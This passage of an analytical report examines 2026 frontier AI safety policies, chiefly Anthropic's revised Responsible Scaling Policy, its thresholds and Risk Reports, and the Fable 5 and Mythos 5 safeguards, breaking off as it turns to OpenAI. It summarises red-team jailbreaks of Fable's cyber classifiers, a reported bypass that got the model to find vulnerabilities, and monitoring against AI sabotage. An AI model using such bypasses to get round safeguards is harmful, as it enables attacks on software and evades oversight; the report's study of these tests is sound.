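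For biological weapons, they decline to give a number. They find the evidence too thin, and say that there are no agreed tests for AI assistance in the later stages of an attack, which could matter most. This is a serious problem for the misuse safety case, whose supporting evidence refers to novices developing pathogens.

### Who chooses the limit

The calculation doesn't determine whether a developer should accept 3 units of harm or 30. Campos and colleagues think regulators should decide through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, where the US limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want companies to set their own limits, consult the public and publish the results. Clymer and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, which would convert the risk levels in its own framework into numbers.

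A developer has a conflict of interest because it earns the revenue from a launch while other people bear most of the harm. If its safeguards leave 6 units of risk, the easiest way to pass is to raise the limit to 6. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses a definition of mitigation that requires a measure to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, so accepting more risk doesn't count.

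Companies' separate risk limits can also add up to more than anyone would have agreed to. If five companies each allow themselves 3 units of risk, the public faces 15. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, but no single company can enforce that total.

Leaving the numbers out of the calculation doesn't remove the guesses, although critics can fairly say that putting numbers on so many guesses gives a false sense of precision. Any company that releases a dangerous model has accepted some level of risk, implied by its choice of safeguards. Without the numbers, outsiders can't see that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve companies below 25% on defining their risk tolerance.

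Murray and colleagues add that vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome is compatible with a developer's prediction that an AI model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if the developer predicts a tenfold increase and damage stays flat, it knows it has to revise its risk model.

Published numbers are also easier to dispute. Campos and colleagues illustrate a risk tolerance with a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event over ten years is about 65%, which many readers would find intolerable.

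This is a good argument for publishing the estimates, but a weaker one for basing a release decision on a single number. If the harm remaining from Heron could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 units, a central estimate of 3 doesn't show that the developer has met its limit. Under the burden of proof that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, Heron would need stronger safeguards.

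## Anthropic's 2026 policy: from fixed safeguard levels to published risk arguments

In May 2025, Anthropic's rules required it to apply the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company instead publishes an argument every three to six months about how much risk its models pose and whether their benefits justify it. Anthropic still plans to apply particular safeguards, but it is no longer obliged to stop if it falls short of a given level of safety.

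### What the rewrite replaced

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

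Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic expects to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table below summarises both, using the thresholds in the July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show |
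|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new kinds | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same for well-resourced groups |
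| Sabotage their developer or another important institution from inside | Report on the systems' behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | The systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log and review all critical development work, assess alignment, and improve internal red-teaming | Neither states, nor the company's own executives, nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

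The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which version 2.2 covered, and has no threshold for cyberattacks.

In the second row, Anthropic's plans for itself differ widely from its recommendations for the industry. Version 2.2 called for the still unspecified ASL-4, while the new policy extends ASL-3 protections to more uses. Yet Anthropic recommends that the industry have something close to SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry-wide standard for the first row but makes no such forecast for the second.

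Anthropic tracks its planned improvements in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal led to the automated red-teaming system that outperformed Anthropic's bug bounties. Anthropic had moderate confidence of meeting that goal by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company can change its goals, but promises to try not to weaken one simply because it has failed to reach it.

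### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic made the change mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

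The thresholds had also become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for abilities that no model yet had. The new policy therefore describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves open how to make it. Anthropic recognises that this flexibility means developers may disagree about what a good argument is.

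GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, gives another justification for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. If admitting a danger has smaller consequences for Anthropic, it may do so sooner.

This is a real advantage, but it arises because the admission obliges the company to do less, which probably makes the company more willing to admit it. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what outsiders do with the extra information.

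*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of Anthropic's 2026 policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that company practices can influence regulation even if they are not ironclad. Legislators may treat the practices as a minimum if political will is strong, and the practices may be the best anyone can get if it is weak.

### When Anthropic would delay

Appendix A contains the remaining commitments to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

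The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The second applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and would delay until it could. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but "will not necessarily delay".

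Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when several companies are close together in AI development and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is or how safe its rivals are, and it expects to lack that information in many cases.

A dangerous finding in biology alone can't trigger these promises either. If Heron's developer had adopted this appendix, it would not be committed to delaying Heron, however much the model helped novices, because Heron doesn't speed up AI research. The developer would still plan to maintain ASL-3 safeguards.

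In April, version 3.1 added a sentence saying that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification of a freedom it already had. The sentence does not oblige the company to pause.

### The charge that Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, reports an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the policy's third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei responded to Calvin's wider list of complaints by citing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including aggressively filtering biological requests and delaying Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these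 decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

Calvin is right on the narrow question, because the old policy promised adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors did and the new one doesn't. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices it isn't obliged to make, but an if-then commitment is supposed to bind the company even when it would rather not comply. A board member therefore conceded much of the critics' case by explaining, as quoted by Semafor, that Anthropic preferred not to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

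Under the new policy, a finding still determines which safeguards Anthropic plans to use, and may require an extra report or an outside review. But no finding about weapons would by itself require the company to stop any longer. The policy also lacks version 2.2's rule that Anthropic must treat a model as past a threshold unless it can show otherwise, which had settled the decision on Opus 4.

Breaking the policy may also have limited legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document. Calvin calls that document weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The state could still act if Anthropic made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

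### How the thresholds moved

Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the May version, a model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to go all the way from design to release, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading experts the team would otherwise need.

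Anthropic said the revision tracked the threat better. The revision lowered the amount of damage required, so a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. But it seems to have raised the amount of help the model must provide. A model that greatly speeds up one difficult step might have counted as "significant help" in February, but would not count in May if the team still needed the specialist for the rest. A company can therefore find that its model significantly helps a well-resourced group but is still below the threshold.

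The threshold for automated AI research changed more often. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI systems improve. These are different because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress, so version 3.1 specified the rate of improvement.

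Under version 3.4, dated 8 July, the threshold is reached if either of two conditions is met. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the rate it would have without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

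Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 also excludes a case that the earlier wording left open. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but everything else slowed down, so that overall progress stayed level, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. When Zinner (2026) checked Anthropic's policy page in November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, he found nothing dated later than August, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force.

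### How a risk argument works for biological weapons

A Risk Report must connect the finding, the safeguards and the conclusion. SB 53 doesn't require a system card to do this. The report covers the threats Anthropic considered, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the absolute risk that remains. It must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether Anthropic meets the industry-wide standard for that threshold.

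If Heron's developer wrote a Risk Report under these rules, the biological part would begin with the threat scenario and the inconclusive uplift study, then describe the safeguards and the red team's results.

To meet the recommended standard, the developer would need a strong case that jailbreaks are hard to use "reliably, sustainably". A jailbreak that took sixty hours of work and produced two answers out of ten would be decent evidence for that. Finally, the developer would explain whether Heron's benefits, perhaps to vaccine research, justified the remaining risk.

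The new policy differs from the old one when the argument fails. Suppose the red team had got nine answers in an afternoon. Version 2.2 would have required the developer to fix the safeguards before release. Under version 3.4, the developer could acknowledge that the absolute risk was high and argue that Heron added little to it, because rivals' models gave the same help. It would have to compare itself with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. If this argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide.

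Anthropic's 2026 policy makes an argument from marginal risk more visible than usual and harder for executives to use alone, but five companies could still each make the same argument in turn.

Anthropic also makes a soft commitment when it publishes a description of a safeguard. It must either keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy departures, usually in the next Risk Report. A later report should disclose a lapse such as the one in which contractors used models without the biological classifiers. Readers can compare successive reports to see whether a safeguard has disappeared, but they can't tell whether Anthropic has described every lapse.

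### What readers could check in August

The August 2026 Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a 186-page report, apparently the same one. It also describes Anthropic's claim that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

The section on automated research shows how much a redaction can hide. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", which was below the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

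METR, the nonprofit evaluator, saw the private version and much other unpublished data. It calculated from the report's figures that the acceleration was 1.97. A reader of the public version couldn't tell whether the acceleration was 1.97 or 1.2, both of which are less than 2. METR thought the public text understated the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. A figure of 1.97 could hardly have counted as "sufficiently far below" 2 under the burden of proof that applied to Opus 4.

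Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its wider study, estimated progress at Anthropic at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. He points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when the company's unreleased models, which outsiders can't normally measure, are included.

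Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's own publications. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement mainly because METR doesn't sell the models.

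### When Anthropic must have an outside review

The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since Anthropic hadn't concluded in August that any model had crossed the research threshold, this rule didn't require METR's review. A report could withhold all the important evidence about biological weapons and still not need an outside review.

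Since version 3.2 (29 April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a public or private review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers can disagree with the company publicly but can't block a model.

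Employees provide another check, because they can see what the company has withheld and object. Version 3.4 weakened this check a little. Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. The same update requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version.

Roughly once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Like the audits in Illinois, this review doesn't cover whether the safeguards are good enough.

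### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic declared the research threshold met in documents for its stock market flotation. On 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to its prospectus quoted by Zinner, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

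The two statements are compatible, because the July wording lets Anthropic act on an acceleration it expects. If Anthropic waited to observe the doubling, it would be acting after the research that caused it. Anthropic had also told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had "activated" part of its policy. Anthropic's wording in the filing was more modest. It said it had made a determination, was still assessing the data, and was "evaluating the implications". It didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

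The determination means that the last row of the table now applies. Anthropic had already finished one item in it, the improved red-teaming. By April it had also launched the security research projects, but the plan calls for completing them. The row also calls for Anthropic to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats from staff or from other AI systems. It sets no deadline for any of this and doesn't require Anthropic to delay training until the work is done.

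It is unclear whether the determination also makes outside review compulsory. The rule applies when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its decision on models it hasn't named and on its overall pace. If it maintains that no existing model qualifies, it could argue that the next report doesn't need a review. A sensible reading would require one, because the threshold can now be met before any single model meets it.

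This episode supports GovAI's point about incentives in one respect. Days before the flotation, Anthropic declared that a threshold had been met, when it could perhaps have waited for firmer data. But METR had just published its estimate, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra had said that the threshold already looked crossed. Outside access may have influenced the declaration at least as much as the lighter consequences of making it.

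### The pause of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic began trading on 19 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a set of "voluntary and unilateral" steps. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

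Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. During the delay, it is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems that better protect model weights.

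Management chose these measures without the policy requiring them. The first commitment in Appendix A depends on a clear lead, but Amodei describes American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". The second depends on strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, which Anthropic hasn't claimed to have. The plans attached to the research threshold don't require a halt either. The pause falls under the sentence added in April, which left Anthropic free to stop in other cases.

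The delay may still be closely connected to the threshold. McCandlish had promised on 5 November to publish an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy, together with new safety measures. The delay also addresses security and alignment, two of the subjects in the threshold's plan. Anthropic may well have acted because of what it found, but it had not promised in advance to do so.

The decision also complicates Anthropic's case for the February rewrite. Anthropic argued then that a developer pausing alone might make the world less safe, but it paused alone nine months later. The two positions are consistent if a six-week delay is acceptable and an open-ended one isn't. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

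Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's larger strategy of staying near the front to draw other companies towards better practices. He thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, and that the strategy therefore speeds up the race without making it safe enough. On that view, a six-week delay is welcome but far too short.

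Even someone less pessimistic about the technology could worry about how the pause ends. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Under version 2.2, it would have had to show that its safeguards met a standard it had written beforehand, but now it can restart training when its executives judge that it is ready.

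## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model released with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but that April the company withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its cyber test results. Only organisations that defend important software could use it. In June, Anthropic released a slightly more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone, with classifiers that block most work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those blocks lifted for vetted partners.

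### Why only defenders got Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them largely by itself. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To give the software industry time to prepare, Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group that includes Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

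Anthropic's June system card compares both Mythos models with Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find a new flaw and gain at least the power to write to memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench: steps completed towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
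| Firefox: write a full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The models score similarly on CyberGym, where they only have to reproduce a flaw that someone has already found. They differ more when they have to turn a flaw into an attack. Opus 4.8 often got partway to a Firefox exploit but rarely finished one.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on simulated networks. Each model succeeded in six of ten attempts to attack a company network. Mythos Preview is the only model to have completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No model completed a third simulation, which had basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. The Institute judged both models capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they are inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so they are weak evidence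 of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

### What separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. They differ in the classifiers around the model and in who may use it.

Anthropic's launch post lists three subjects for Fable's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. The system card adds a fourth, the development of frontier AI models. When a classifier detects one of these subjects in an Anthropic app, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they choose to fall back to Opus 4.8. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

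Anthropic also relies on the fallback to argue that Fable's cyber abilities are safe to release. It argues that someone who asks Fable for help with an attack gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would already have given. This is an argument from marginal risk, with Anthropic's own older model as the baseline, and it depends on how well the classifiers work.

| Version planned in June 2026 | Who may use it | Cyber blocks | Broad biology and chemistry blocks |
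|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Project Glasswing partners | Off | Apparently on |
| Biology access programme | A small number of life-science researchers | On | Off |

Anthropic's launch post refers to the third version inconsistently, in one place as Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed and in another as Mythos 5.

Heron's developer made a similar arrangement when it gave verified vaccine researchers looser classifiers. A classifier can't reliably distinguish a defender from an attacker if both ask the same question, so the developer has to check who is asking. Anthropic also said it would keep all traffic on both models for 30 days, to help it detect attacks spread over many requests.

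### Cyber blocks that no threshold required

Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU Code has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone, develop new methods and adapt to stay inside its target. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, then said it had "chosen" to add blocks because the model had performed so strongly.

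The test results clearly explain the blocks, but a reader couldn't have predicted the blocks from the two tiers. A reader probably couldn't have predicted the April restriction either, since Mythos Preview scored slightly lower than a Tier 1 model on most tests. SB 53 holds a company to the promises in its framework, so Anthropic can probably remove a safeguard that it added by choice.

The blocks work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to stop the conversation. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagging took 27 turns on average, so an attacker might make some progress first.

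Red-teamers then tried to get past the blocks. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete attack. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so this partial success came quickly. The Institute was still testing when Fable launched. It warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had to adapt its methods.

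The launch post also cites over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, the contest that took roughly that long tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants found two jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks. In a private contest on Fable itself, all 2,000 attempts failed, but participants couldn't automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after being blocked.

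Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable was harder to misuse than the models already on sale. Anthropic didn't use any of these results to estimate how much risk remained, which Clymer and colleagues' method would have required.

### Why Fable 5 went offline in June

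Anthropic released both versions on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to the company statement quoted in *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026).

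Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company considered the bypass minor because it reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

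Anthropic changed the safeguards before Fable returned, training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

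This account comes from the company, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. If it is accurate, the order was a poor match for the finding. Mythos's partners were meant to work without Fable's blocks, so a weakness in those blocks was little reason to take Mythos away from them. An American criminal could also have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

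The dispute also showed that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were serious, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to step in. Anthropic began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The score would help determine the developer's response, much as a capability threshold determines a model's safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government more access to models and their safeguards before release.

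### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the specialists needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model scored 56% on virology questions with images, far above the experts' average. On two long virology tasks it scored 77% and 91%, on either side of the company's 80% line. Anthropic treated the threshold as reached and applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, as it had when it introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

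The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to an engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

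With only six teams, the ranking could partly be luck. The task was also defensive, so the result applies to weapons work only if that requires similar skills. But CB-2 is about whether a model can replace a specialist, and this exercise tested that more directly than a written exam could.

Other evidence was mixed. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, although the model made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Expert red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, but found that it rarely produced new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them.

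### Significant uplift, but below the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but also said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because the May wording of the threshold requires the model to replace a specialist.

Anthropic had adopted that wording only two weeks before the release. Mythos 5 might have crossed the February threshold, which required less help from the model but a more destructive weapon. Anthropic was presumably already testing the model when it changed the wording. That timing makes it harder for outsiders to accept the new threshold as neutral, even if it describes the danger better.

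The company also treated uncertainty differently for the two thresholds. When it couldn't be sure about CB-1, it assumed that the model had crossed it. It thought Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2, but assumed that the model hadn't crossed it. One limitation it weighed was that it couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. This is a weak reason for putting the model below the threshold, because untested designs could either work or fail. A model near the border could hardly have met the burden of proof in version 2.2 of the policy.

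In practice, Fable's broad biology classifiers provide much of the protection Anthropic had planned for a model that crossed CB-2, but they don't protect the weights. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security and conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of using the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could help well-resourced groups, which are also the attackers best able to steal it. The new classifiers therefore address only part of the danger. Anthropic said it didn't think well-resourced states were prioritising theft of the model, or that the risk of theft was higher than for other models on the market. It judged the overall risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

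The safeguards therefore have quite different origins:

| Subject | Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 | Safeguard on Fable 5 | Why Anthropic applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 treated as reached | Narrow classifiers, bug bounty and weight security | The policy calls for ASL-3 protections |
| New chemical and biological weapons | CB-2 not crossed, but near the border | Opus 4.8 answers most biology and chemistry requests | The tests worried the company |
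| Cyberattacks | Tier 1, the lower tier | Two-stage blocks | The scores were unusually high |
| Automated AI research | Threshold not crossed | Blocks on building frontier models | Rivals might build dangerous models faster, with weaker safeguards |

Only the first row shows an if-then commitment working as intended. Anthropic gives reasons for the blocks in the other three, which is more than SB 53 requires, but it could have reported the same formal findings and released the model without those blocks.

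### What changed by September

The June blocks were broad partly because Anthropic was in a hurry. It said it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. On 7 August, Anthropic made a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change let users get answers to many more everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result.

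Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks exploit development. This fits the test results better than the June blocks did, because the Mythos models' largest lead over Opus 4.8 was in turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new safeguards block 60% fewer harmless cyber requests, partly because of this change. Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day rule by letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new monitoring system is ready.

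Vetted life-science researchers can use Mythos 5.1 without certain biology safeguards, and Anthropic promised in its September system card to give cyber defenders similar access soon. Any large business customer can use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes for a person to review.

Anthropic again treated CB-1 as reached and judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It repeated the crop exercise with five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. No expert red-teamer rated the model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic kept the expanded biology safeguards anyway because of the model's advanced abilities.

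Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, was likewise judged to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 4.8 seems to have received the same judgment, yet it answers the biology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer. Anthropic decides case by case how much biology a model between CB-1 and CB-2 will discuss, so knowing which thresholds the model has crossed isn't enough to predict this.

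## GPT-5.3-Codex: what a High cyber rating required of OpenAI

Anthropic added cyber blocks to Fable 5 although none of its thresholds required them. OpenAI's policy does have a cyber threshold that requires safeguards, and the company first applied it in February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a week, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by omitting one of those safeguards.

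### High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers three "tracked categories" of capability, each with two thresholds:

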